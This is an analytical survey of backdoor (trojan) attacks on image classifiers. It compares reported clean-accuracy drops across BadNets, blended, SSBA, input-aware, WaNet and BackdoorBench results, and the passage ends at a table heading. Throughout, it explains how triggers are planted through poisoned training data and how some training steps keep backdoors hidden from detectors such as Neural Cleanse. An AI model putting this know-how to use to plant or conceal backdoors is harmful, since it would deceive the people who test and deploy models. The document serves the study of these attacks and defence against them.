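# How much clean accuracy do backdoor attacks cost image classifiers? The reported figures

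## What a clean-accuracy drop measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". An attacker can train a backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, into the classifier so that it returns a label the attacker chose when a picture contains a particular trigger, such as a patch, an overlay or a slight distortion. On ordinary pictures, the backdoored classifier works much as any other would. Papers on these attacks, which began to appear in 2017, usually report that the backdoor lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point. Judging that claim takes some care because the figure is a difference between two models, and papers vary in how they choose the comparison model and how they express the difference.

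### How altered images produce a backdoor

Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which use large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn pixel values into a score for each label. The training program feeds the network a small batch of labelled images, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network's scores depart from the labels), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It goes through the whole collection of images many times. Developers then test the network on images they held back from training, because a network can do well on its training images simply by fitting their peculiarities.

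Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto photographs of stop signs and changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit". The altered photographs go into training alongside thousands of ordinary ones. At first the network classifies an altered photograph as a stop sign, because everything except the square looks like the stop signs that kept their proper label. That answer disagrees with the new label, so the loss is high and training adjusts the weights. Adjustments that make the network call every stop sign a speed limit don't last, because they raise the loss on the ordinary stop signs. The adjustments that last tie the yellow square to "speed limit", because only the altered photographs contain the square.

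After training, the backdoored network labels a plain stop sign "stop" and a stop sign with a yellow square "speed limit". Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photo as "speed limit" with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

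A backdoor attack might lower accuracy on clean images in several ways. The altered photograph may replace a clean one in the training set, and weights used to detect the trigger are less available for telling road signs apart. If the network cannot learn the trigger, the altered photograph is simply a mislabeled training example.

How much of the training set the attacker has altered is the poisoning ratio:

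poisoning ratio = altered training images ÷ all training images

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines the ratio as the share of all training images that are altered. At a ratio of 5%, a training set of 50,000 images contains 2,500 altered ones. Papers build the set differently, however. Gu and colleagues copied a share of the images, altered the copies and added them to the originals, so copying 10% gives a ratio of about 9.1% and keeps every original. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaces the originals instead. Two papers that both report 10% can therefore train on different numbers of unaltered images.

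### Two test scores and a subtraction

Researchers test a backdoored model twice. On untriggered test images they measure clean accuracy:

clean accuracy = untriggered test images labelled correctly ÷ all untriggered test images

Then they add the trigger to test images and count how often the model returns the target class, the label the attacker wants:

attack success rate = triggered images from other classes labelled as the target class ÷ all triggered images from other classes

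Guo and colleagues' definition counts only images from other classes. In a test set with ten equally large classes, a tenth of the images already belong to the target class, so a model without a backdoor would score about 10% if they were included.

The cost of the backdoor needs a further model, one trained without the attack:

clean-accuracy drop = clean accuracy of the comparable clean model − clean accuracy of the backdoored model

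The result is in percentage points. A positive number is a loss, and a negative one means that the backdoored model did better. A comparable clean model, or matched baseline, has the same architecture, data, training schedule and length of training as the backdoored one. Without a matched baseline, the result also includes the effects of other differences between the models. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) presents an attack that needs very few altered images. At its default poisoning ratio of 0.01%, the attacker alters about ten images in a training set of 100,000, yet one of the paper's models loses 5.2 points. Ten images could conceivably cause that loss, but a mismatch between the two training runs seems more likely to me. The paper's tables do not separate the two explanations.

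Names and signs also vary between papers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), "CA" is the clean model's accuracy and "BA" the backdoored model's, while in *The Eminence in Shadow* "CA" is the backdoored model's accuracy. *The Eminence in Shadow* also reverses the subtraction, so an "ACC Drop" of −5.2% is a loss and +0.3% a gain. In *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use "clean accuracy drop" both for accuracy lost to an attack and for accuracy lost to a defence. Many papers don't report clean accuracy at all. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found clean accuracy in only about 48% of those from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences.

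### What the attacker controls and what the trigger does

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker supplies altered training data and somebody else trains the model normally. Most such attacks change labels, but a clean-label attack adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs the training, as a contractor or the publisher of a downloadable model might. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) lists another route, editing a model directly without poisoning any data.

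Control over training bears on the drop because it lets the attacker work on clean accuracy directly. Pang and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a sum:

total loss = loss on triggered images + λ × loss on ordinary images

Raising λ puts more weight on ordinary images. The attacker can also change the training procedure. Nguyen and Tran give 10% of the images the trigger warp and the target label, and another 20% a randomly disturbed warp and the correct label, so that the network learns to respond to the trigger warp and not to warping in general. A quoted poisoning ratio of 10% leaves out that other 20%.

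The boundary between data poisoning and control of training is not always clear. The attacker in *BadNets* was a malicious trainer, and Gu and colleagues adjusted training settings in some runs, but *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standardized comparison of attacks and defences, classifies the same attack as data poisoning.

Attacks also differ in which class they make the network assign to triggered images. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image is assigned to a single target class. An all-to-all attack shifts each class to the next, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4, and the last class wraps round to the first. The network must still recognise the true class of a triggered image to give the shifted answer. The attack success rate counts these shifted answers across all classes, since there is no single target class to leave out. The stop-sign attack changes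 the label of only one class, to one other class. A drop in clean accuracy measured for one type of attack need not hold for another.

### Four datasets

Most of the published figures come from a few public image collections.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Test images in one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | about 126 |
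| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 | 500 |

CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32-pixel colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Each class has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images, according to Alex Krizhevsky, who created the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains images of road signs that Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues cut from about ten hours of video shot from a car, according to their paper *Man vs. Computer*. Its classes differ in size, so common signs count for more in the overall accuracy than rare ones.

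Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class. Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet* documentation notes that the official test set was released without labels, so the 10,000 images on which papers report accuracy are presumably the labelled validation images. The 50,000 ImageNet images in the table are also the validation set. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on ImageNet, which is by far the closest of the four datasets to a realistic task. The "ImageNet" in *TrojanZoo* has only ten classes, though, so readers need to check which dataset the name refers to.

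### One drop, several ways to state it

Suppose a clean model scores 94.0% and its backdoored counterpart scores 93.1%, a drop of 0.9 percentage points. In every 1,000 pictures, the clean model makes 60 mistakes and the backdoored one makes 69, which is 15% more. If the scores are instead 99.0% and 98.1%, the drop is still 0.9 points, but mistakes rise from 10 to 19 per 1,000, an increase of 90%. For someone who uses the model to read road signs, the number of mistakes is probably more useful than the drop in points.

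The same drop in clean accuracy raises the number of errors by a larger proportion when the baseline accuracy is higher. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported clean accuracies of 98.11% on GTSRB, 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet for PreAct-ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network. Losing one percentage point from those baselines would mean about 53% more errors on GTSRB, 16% more on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% more on Tiny ImageNet.

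A "1% drop" usually means one percentage point, but it could mean 1% of the original accuracy, which on that Tiny ImageNet model is only 0.58 points. Some papers report drops as fractions. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, gives its largest loss from a backdoor as 0.0330, or 3.3 points. An average can also hide an uneven loss across classes. On CIFAR-10, a drop of 0.9 points is a net loss of 90 correct answers, and if all 90 were in one class, accuracy on that class would drop by nine points.

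### Why the figure matters, and where one point comes from

The size of the clean-accuracy drop matters in practice because people use accuracy to decide whether to accept a model. Gu and colleagues describe a user who hands training to an outside firm, tests the returned model on held-back images, and accepts it if accuracy reaches some target. Those images contain no trigger, so a backdoor that barely lowers clean accuracy passes the test. The user also has no matched baseline, so if the target is loose, even a drop of several points may go unnoticed. The drop also helps show whether hidden conditional behaviour must reduce a model's ordinary performance. Gu and colleagues pictured a backdoor as a separate trigger detector added to a normal network, and asked whether a network of fixed size could do both jobs. A drop near zero, measured against a matched baseline and with a high attack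 success rate, is evidence that it can.

Treating one point as the limit of a small drop is a convention with no statistical basis, and it doesn't establish whether a drop exceeds the chance variation between training runs and test samples. Gu and colleagues wrote of a "less than 1% drop" in 2017, and Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) still claim a loss of less than 1% in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. Other papers are less strict. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes all its backdoored models as close to the baseline in accuracy, though even the architecture that lost least, a vision transformer, had gaps of up to just under 1.5 points.

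In their 2020 comparison, Pang and colleagues allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to 3 points and enforced the limit by controlling how long each attack's optimization ran, so the size of the drop was partly their choice. Within that limit, they found that attackers could greatly increase attack success with a disproportionately small loss of clean accuracy. The 2026 *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, which used simple classifiers on small greyscale images, found attack success rates of at least 96.67% in every backdoor condition. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 1.15 points on handwritten digits. The 3.3-point loss came from a linear classifier on pictures of clothing, with 20% of the training data poisoned.

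## What the original attack papers reported

Five attacks recur in later comparisons of clean accuracy: BadNets (2017), the blended attack (2017), the input-aware attack (2020), the sample-specific attack (SSBA, 2020) and WaNet (2021). Neither 2017 paper used CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, although figures on those datasets are often given for all five attacks. Gu and colleagues tested BadNets on US and Swedish road signs and on MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested the blended attack only on faces.

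Any CIFAR-10 figure for either attack therefore comes from a later reproduction. Such reproductions are routine. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes reproductions of earlier attacks on digits, traffic signs and faces. A reproduction can differ a good deal from the original. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced SSBA and compared it with BadNets and the blended attack. They used the same small white square for both older attacks, opaque for BadNets and faint for the blended attack, whereas Chen and colleagues' original blended triggers covered the whole picture.

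### Attacks through the training data

The simplest trigger is a mark pasted onto the image. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues brightened one pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in an ordinary digit. On road signs they used a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, scaled to the size of the sign. The network still trained on every original image. When training on the altered digits failed to converge, they changed the step size and batch size until it did. These changes probably helped clean accuracy but made the baseline a less exact match.

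Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that a person checking the training images would miss, so they mixed a second image faintly into the whole photograph:

altered photograph = α × pattern + (1 − α) × original photograph

The pattern was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, and α set its strength. With α at 0.02, the altered photograph is 98% face and 2% cartoon. The attacker adds between 115 and 1,154 such photographs, each labelled as the person the attacker wants to impersonate, to about 600,000 ordinary ones. Somebody else then trains the network in the usual way, with no step to protect clean accuracy. If clean accuracy falls only slightly, that is because the altered photographs are few and replace none of the ordinary ones. The attacker can also strengthen the trigger after training. Chen and colleagues trained on the cartoon at 2% or 5% and attacked with it at 10% or 20%.

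In SSBA the trigger is different for every picture. Li and colleagues took the idea from steganography, the hiding of messages in images. They trained an encoder to hide a short string in a picture as faint noise, together with a decoder that recovers the string. They penalised the encoder for visible changes. The attacker runs a tenth of the training images through the encoder, using a string that stands for the target class, and relabels them as that class. The noise differs between pictures but always carries the same string, which the classifier learns to link with the target class. The altered images replace clean ones, so the classifier trains on a tenth fewer clean images than the baseline does. The attacker does not control the training and so cannot make up for that loss there.

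### Attacks that control training

Nguyen and Tran's *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) also gives every picture its own trigger, but here the attacker trains the trigger generator and the classifier together. Each time an image comes up in training, the program draws one of three treatments at random:

- With probability 0.8, the image stays as it is.
- With probability 0.1, the generator makes a trigger for the image, and the program adds it and changes the label to the target class.
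- With probability 0.1, the image receives a trigger that the generator made for a different image, and keeps its correct label.

The last of these is cross-trigger training. It teaches the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the picture it was made for. An extra term in the loss keeps the generator from making the same trigger every time:

diversity loss = difference between two images ÷ difference between their triggers

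The diversity loss is large when two quite different images get nearly the same trigger. Nguyen and Tran tried training without it on CIFAR-10, and the generator settled on a single pattern. Cross-trigger training then became contradictory, because the same image with the same trigger was supposed to get both its true label and the target class. The classifier never converged, and its clean accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance level. When they removed cross-trigger training as well, the classifier converged and behaved like an ordinary BadNets model. The diversity loss therefore protects clean accuracy from a problem that the attack's own training procedure creates.

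The random draw probably also protects clean accuracy. In a fixed poisoned dataset such as SSBA's, a tenth of the images never appear in clean form. In the input-aware attack, the program makes a new draw on every pass, so each image appears clean about four times out of five. At a 10% ratio, the classifier therefore loses much less clean data than it would with a fixed dataset.

WaNet's trigger is a slight warp of the image. Nguyen and Tran randomly shift each point in a four-by-four grid over the image, smooth those shifts into a map that covers every pixel, and apply the same map to every image they poison. They also train the model on correctly labelled images with a randomly disturbed warp, which they call noise mode.

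Cross-trigger training in the input-aware attack and noise mode in WaNet both add correctly labelled pictures that resemble triggered ones. When Nguyen and Tran left out either step on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed about the same, although they give no figures for the WaNet comparison. But leaving out either step allowed *Neural Cleanse* to detect the backdoor. This method looks for an unusually small change that makes the classifier assign any picture to one class. Without noise mode, the WaNet classifier responded to tiny pixel artefacts that the warping leaves behind.

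These training steps also protect accuracy on pictures that carry the wrong trigger. Without cross-trigger training, that accuracy was around 10% on CIFAR-10. With it, the input-aware classifier reached 88.16% in 2020, 6.5 points below its accuracy on clean pictures. In 2021, WaNet reached 93.55% on randomly warped pictures, compared with 94.15% on clean ones. The clean-accuracy drop doesn't include either figure, but a user whose camera slightly distorts pictures might notice the difference.

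### The figures

The table gives accuracies and ratios in percent and drops in percentage points. Where a row covers several settings, it gives the range.

| Attack and setting | Dataset | Architecture | Poisoning ratio | Clean baseline | Backdoored accuracy | Drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one digit to another, worst of 90 pairs | MNIST | small convolutional network | not stated | 99.5 | 99.33 | 0.17 | at least 99.91 |
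| BadNets, all-to-all | MNIST | small convolutional network | not stated | 99.50 | 99.52 | −0.02 | 99.44 |
| BadNets, yellow square | US road signs | Faster R-CNN | not stated | 90.0 | 89.3 | 0.7 | 90.3 |
| BadNets, bomb | US road signs | Faster R-CNN | not stated | 90.0 | 87.1 | 2.9 | 94.2 |
| BadNets, flower | US road signs | Faster R-CNN | not stated | 90.0 | 90.2 | −0.2 | 93.7 |
| BadNets, yellow square, random wrong label | US road signs | Faster R-CNN | not stated | 90.0 | 86.4 | 3.6 | 98.7 (any wrong label) |
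| Blended, cartoon at 2%, 115–577 images (3 settings) | YouTube faces | DeepID | 0.02–0.10 | 97.83 | 97.13–97.26 | 0.57–0.70 | 83.0–99.9 |
| Blended, cartoon at 2%, 1,154 images | YouTube faces | DeepID | 0.19 | 97.83 | 95.59 | 2.24 | 99.9 |
| Blended, cartoon at 5% (4 settings) | YouTube faces | DeepID | 0.02–0.19 | 97.83 | 97.22–97.73 | 0.10–0.61 | 75.4–99.99 |
| Blended, noise at 10% (4 settings) | YouTube faces | DeepID | 0.02–0.19 | 97.83 | 96.91–97.81 | 0.02–0.92 | 68.9–100 |
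| Blended, noise at 20% (4 settings) | YouTube faces | DeepID | 0.02–0.19 | 97.83 | 97.72–97.90 | −0.07–0.11 | 97.4–100 |
| Input-aware | MNIST | small convolutional network | 10, plus 10 cross-trigger | missing | 99.54 | unknown | 99.54 |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10, plus 10 cross-trigger | missing | 94.65 | unknown | 99.32 |
| Input-aware | GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10, plus 10 cross-trigger | missing | 99.27 | unknown | 99.84 |
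| WaNet | MNIST | small convolutional network | 10, plus 20 noise | missing | 99.52 | unknown | 99.86 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10, plus 20 noise | missing | 94.15 | unknown | 99.55 |
| WaNet | GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10, plus 20 noise | missing | 98.97 | unknown | 98.78 |
| WaNet | CelebA faces, 8 classes | ResNet-18 | 10, plus 20 noise | missing | 78.99 | unknown | 99.33 |
| SSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 10 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
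| SSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | VGG-16 | 10 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 98.6 |
| SSBA | MS-Celeb-1M faces, 100 people | ResNet-18 | 10 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.8 | 100 |
| SSBA | MS-Celeb-1M faces, 100 people | VGG-16 | 10 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 0.6 | 100 |

The success rates for the blended attack come from the strongest trigger that Chen and colleagues tried with each pattern, which was 20% for the cartoon and 50% for the noise. The share of training images that carried the trigger is missing for each BadNets result, although Gu and colleagues say the MNIST attack works when that share is 10%.

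If each blended setting counts separately, the table has 33 entries, and 26 of them have a baseline from the same paper. The drop in clean accuracy is below one point in 23 of those 26. Accuracy rose in three of the 23, by about two digits in 10,000 for BadNets with all-to-all labels on MNIST, 0.2 points for BadNets with the flower on road signs, and about nine faces in 12,830 for the blended attack with 230 noise-covered images at 20%. These gains are more likely due to chance than to any benefit from the backdoor. The other three drops are 2.24, 2.9 and 3.6 points.

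The share of 23 out of 26 is weaker evidence than it seems, because sixteen of the entries are blended settings that all use the same clean score of 97.83%. If that score were slightly high or low by chance, all sixteen entries would shift together. Of the other ten entries, eight fall below one point.

### Where the cost passed one point

In 2017 Gu and colleagues introduced their road-sign result as a drop of less than 1%. That is true for the yellow square and flower triggers when the attack turns stop signs into speed-limit signs. The drop is at least 1% for the bomb trigger, and for the yellow square when the attacker will accept any wrong label. In that last attack, each triggered sign in the training set carries a randomly chosen wrong label, so the network has no consistent answer to learn. The attack also alters signs of every class, not only stop signs. Either difference could explain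 why the yellow square lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points in one attack and 3.6 in the other.

One class also lost much more accuracy than the averages show. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square, 76.3% with the bomb and 84.7% with the flower, while accuracy on warning signs rose in all three cases. The published averages are consistent with a test set in which nearly half the signs are warnings and fewer than a quarter are speed limits, so the gain on warnings offset much of the loss. If the three classes counted equally, accuracy would drop by about 1.7 points with the yellow square and 4.3 with the bomb. The flower model, which beat the baseline overall, would be 0.4 points below it.

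The direction of the change is odd, because extra training images labelled "speed limit" should, if anything, make the network give that answer more often and so do better on real speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues do not explain this. The dataset has only 8,612 images, so some of the changes in per-class accuracy may be due to chance.

Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when a user downloads the backdoored US network and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, 2.2 points better than a network retrained from a backdoor-free US model. They then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger. At a factor of 20, clean accuracy was 68.3%. They describe this as a 3% drop, but it is 4.4 points below the backdoor-free network's 72.7%. At a factor of 100, the drop reaches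 13.3 points. Strengthening the backdoor this way lowers clean accuracy, and the attacker chooses how much to give up.

The blended attack lowered clean accuracy more when the pattern was fainter. With 1,154 altered photographs, the cartoon lowered it by 2.24 points at 2% strength and 0.61 at 5%, and the noise lowered it by 0.92 points at 10% and 0.11 at 20%. A face with a 2% cartoon over it differs very little from the original, so the network may mistake some ordinary faces for altered ones. Chen and colleagues also accepted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, so faces classified correctly but with a lower probability may have counted as errors. A fainter trigger doesn't always reduce clean accuracy, though. When Nguyen and Tran weakened WaNet's warp on CIFAR-10 in 2021, the attack began to fail but clean accuracy stayed level.

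Some of the larger reported drops come from attacks that a paper ran for comparison with its own. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested BadNets, their version of the blended attack, and their own attack, SSBA, on the MS-Celeb-1M faces at a 10% poisoning ratio. With ResNet-18, BadNets reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points, the blended attack by 1.6 and SSBA by 0.8. With VGG-16, the drops were 1.1, 1.4 and 0.6. They wrote that SSBA reduced accuracy less than both other attacks on both datasets, but on their ImageNet subset, the ResNet-18 backdoored with BadNets scored 0.1 points above the clean one.

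SSBA's figure on faces is not very stable either. The 0.8-point drop comes from a run with person 0 as the target class. When Li and colleagues used person 1, 2 or 3 instead, ResNet-18 scored 97.3%, 97.6% and 97.2%, against a clean baseline of 97.3%. Changing the target class alone moved clean accuracy by up to 1.1 points, more than the reported drop. In another test, they hid the string with an encoder trained on ImageNet pictures instead of faces, and the drop grew to 1.7 points. They describe that attack as about as effective as the original, which is fair for its success rate of 99.5% but overstates its clean accuracy.

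### Seven accuracies without a baseline

Seven entries in the table list no accuracy drop because neither the input-aware paper nor the WaNet paper reports a clean model's accuracy. Both papers say their backdoored classifiers are as accurate on clean images as ordinary classifiers. That may well be true, since 94.65% on CIFAR-10 and 99.27% on GTSRB are good scores for a PreAct-ResNet18, but the same training without the attack could have produced scores a point higher.

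The clean scores in the 2024 BackdoorBench comparison, 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 98.11% on GTSRB for the same architecture, are not a suitable baseline for the 2020 and 2021 results. Measured against them, both attacks would appear to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, by 0.5 and 0.86 points respectively for WaNet and by 1.0 and 1.16 for the input-aware attack. It is more likely that the classifiers in the original papers were better trained, through a longer schedule or different settings, in which case the subtraction would measure the difference in training.

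The WaNet paper's own figures differ by amounts that matter here. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different random warp, and reported in an appendix a clean accuracy of 94.42%, with a spread of 0.08 points. The main result, 94.15%, is well outside that spread. An all-to-all version, which ought to be harder to learn, scored 94.43%. For CelebA, where the task is to sort faces into eight combinations of make-up, open mouth and smile, the table gives 78.99% and the text gives 79.77%. Even with a proper baseline, the calculated accuracy loss would differ by 0.78 points depending on which figure was used.

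### Why authors report settings with a small cost

Researchers who propose an attack have to show that it works, and these researchers count clean accuracy as part of that. Gu and colleagues consider a backdoor a failure if it leads the user to reject the model. Chen and colleagues set out to compare attacks while keeping clean accuracy above 95%. Li and colleagues include performance on clean images in their definition of an effective attack, and they print the best attack's scores in bold. A researcher who finds that a setting lowers clean accuracy by five points will probably think it needs more work.

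The attacker picks the trigger, its strength, the target class and the poisoning ratio. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues raised the share of triggered images from 10% to 33% and then 50%. Errors on clean digits rose, while errors on triggered digits, measured against the attacker's labels, fell. Since the attack already worked at 10%, they had little reason to feature the higher ratios, which hurt clean accuracy more. A low ratio also appeals to attackers because fewer altered images are easier to slip into a dataset and harder to find there.

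Choosing which version of a network to keep can also make the results look better than they are. Chen and colleagues trained their clean DeepID network for 450 passes and kept the version that scored best on the test set. They presumably did the same for the backdoored networks. This raises both scores, so much of the effect should cancel when one is subtracted from the other, but it would hide swings in a backdoored network's clean accuracy during training.

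Gu and colleagues reported the drops of 2.9 and 3.6 points, and Chen and colleagues reported the 2.24. Li and colleagues' main result on faces used the least favourable of the four target classes they tried. The results therefore don't show that anyone discarded unwelcome figures. Selection is easier to see in the prose. Gu and colleagues mention the drop of less than 1% in their introduction, and Chen and colleagues write in their remarks on the blended attack that clean accuracy did not decrease. People who cite a paper tend to repeat sentences like these rather than the worst row of a table.

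A real attacker would also try several settings and keep one with a small loss of clean accuracy, so these results are reasonable evidence of what a careful attacker can achieve. They are much weaker evidence about a backdoor made carelessly, or under constraints that ruled out such settings.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) doesn't report what a clean model would have scored, and none of its three reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, asked for that figure. The reviewers asked about novelty, rival attacks, further defences and the visibility of the trigger. One also asked whether the accuracies came from training or test images, and requested a test against a particular defence and results at other values of the two probabilities that govern poisoning and cross-trigger training. The published paper includes the extra defence and the extra probabilities.

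## The same attacks under one protocol in BackdoorBench

The original papers tested their attacks on different networks and datasets, so their results don't show which attack lowers clean accuracy most. In 2022, Wu and colleagues published the first version of BackdoorBench, which runs eight attacks through the same code, and many of the drops in clean accuracy are larger than in the original papers. When the attacker alters 10% of CIFAR-10, only two of the eight attacks lower the clean accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 by less than one percentage point, compared with five when the attacker alters 5%.

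### What the benchmark holds constant

Five of the eight attacks are BadNets, the blended attack, SSBA, the input-aware attack and WaNet. The other three are:

- LC, the label-consistent attack, is a clean-label attack. It changes pictures of the target class so slightly that they look the same to a person, but a clean network represents them much like triggered pictures of other classes.
- SIG, also a clean-label attack, lays a regular wave pattern over pictures of the target class.
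- LF, the low-frequency attack, covers the picture with a smooth pattern and changes the label. The attacker finds a pattern that misleads a clean network on many pictures, then filters out the fine detail that makes other triggers easy to detect.

Wu and colleagues trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and as many training images as CIFAR-10. They used poisoning ratios of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They tested each attack with each of nine defences and with none, which makes 8,000 combinations. Only the 800 without a defence isolate the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy, because defences change clean accuracy too.

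Wu, Chen and colleagues list the training settings in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*. Every attack is all-to-one, with class 0 as the target. Networks train for 100 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 50 on GTSRB and 200 on Tiny ImageNet. The BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 is a 3×3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner. The blended trigger is the Hello Kitty cartoon at 20% strength, at least four times the strength Chen and colleagues used in training in 2017. WaNet and the input-aware attack use a different learning-rate schedule from the rest, which may explain part of their low clean accuracy.

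Wu and colleagues did not tune each attack for each network and dataset. They used the values recommended in the original papers where there were any. Otherwise they looked for values that gave results close to the published ones in the same setting, then used those values in all other settings. A real attacker would adjust the attack to the network at hand, so the benchmark probably overstates how much clean accuracy a careful attacker would lose.

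All the main results also use a single random seed, 0, which fixes chance elements such as the network's starting weights. Wu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 runs on PreAct-ResNet18 with five seeds and found that attack success without a defence varied little. They published the spread only for attack success, so the tables don't directly show how much clean accuracy varies between runs.

It is unclear whether training included augmentation (random cropping or flipping of the training pictures). The 2022 paper describes basic training without such extras, but in their 2024 extension of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues suggest that networks learn the BadNets trigger slowly because the small patch does not survive augmentation. If training did include random crops, some could have cut off a patch in the corner, leaving a mislabelled picture with no trigger.

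### Choosing the clean score

The supplement's full CIFAR-10 tables give the accuracy of every backdoored model but not of a clean model. The main 2022 paper reports 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18 with normal training, and the 2024 paper reports 93.65% for the same network and dataset.

Runs in which the backdoor failed provide two more estimates. Neither BadNets nor SSBA produced a working backdoor when the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training images (50 of 50,000).

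| Model (PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, 2022 paper | 93.90 | not applicable |
| Clean model, 2024 paper | 93.65 | not applicable |
| BadNets at 0.1%, 2022 | 93.61 | 1.23 |
| SSBA at 0.1%, 2022 | 93.89 | 1.62 |

A clean network that misclassifies 6% of pictures, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other nine classes, would assign about 0.7% of pictures to any given wrong class. Success rates of 1.23% and 1.62% are therefore not far from what a network without a backdoor would produce. The benchmark must also exclude pictures of the target class from the attack success rate, because including them would raise it to about 10%.

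The failed runs are useful because they used the same attack code and schedule as the successful ones, but any drop calculated from them is an estimate. The drops below use 93.90%, which comes from the same 2022 study as the backdoored models. This is the highest of the four scores, so the drops are at the upper end of the plausible range. Using the lowest score, 93.61%, would make every drop on this network 0.29 points smaller.

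### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

These are the 2022 results for PreAct-ResNet18 without a defence. Accuracies and success rates are in percent, drops in percentage points.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, 10% poisoned | Attack success | Drop | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Attack success | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 | 95.03 | 2.58 | 92.64 | 88.74 | 1.26 |
| Blended | 93.47 | 99.92 | 0.43 | 93.67 | 99.61 | 0.23 |
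| LC | 84.59 | 99.92 | 9.31 | 93.29 | 99.50 | 0.61 |
| SIG | 84.48 | 98.27 | 9.42 | 93.64 | 97.09 | 0.26 |
| LF | 93.19 | 99.28 | 0.71 | 93.35 | 98.03 | 0.55 |
| SSBA | 92.88 | 97.86 | 1.02 | 93.27 | 94.91 | 0.63 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 | 98.26 | 3.23 | 91.52 | 90.20 | 2.38 |
| WaNet | 91.25 | 89.73 | 2.65 | 91.76 | 85.50 | 2.14 |

At a 10% poisoning ratio, the blended attack and LF reduce clean accuracy by less than one point, whichever of the four clean scores is used for comparison. SSBA reduces it by 1.02 points against the 2022 baseline and by 0.73 against the lowest estimate. BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack reduce it by between two and just over three points against any of the four scores. LC and SIG reduce it by more than nine points because, at that ratio, they alter every training image of the target class.

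At 5%, LC and SIG reduce clean accuracy by well under a point. BadNets is now the borderline case, with a drop of 1.26 points from the 2022 baseline, 1.01 from the 2024 baseline and 0.97 from the failed BadNets run. A paper could accurately report the same model's drop as more or less than one point, depending on which baseline it used.

The drops are larger when measured as the relative increase in errors. The clean network misclassifies 610 of the 10,000 test images, and the BadNets model at 10% misclassifies 868, or 42% more. The blended attack at 10% adds only 43 errors, or 7%.

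For WaNet and the input-aware attack, the benchmark's models are worse than those in the original papers. Nguyen and Tran reported clean accuracies of 94.15% and 94.65% on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and the same 10% ratio, 2.9 and 4.0 points above the benchmark's figures. WaNet's attack success rate was also higher in the original paper, at 99.55% compared with 89.73% in the benchmark. So the search for settings that gave comparable results did not bring every attack up to its published level.

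### The cost at lower poisoning ratios

Wu and colleagues give clean accuracy at all five ratios for three attacks. The table shows each drop from 93.90%, with the attack success rate in brackets.

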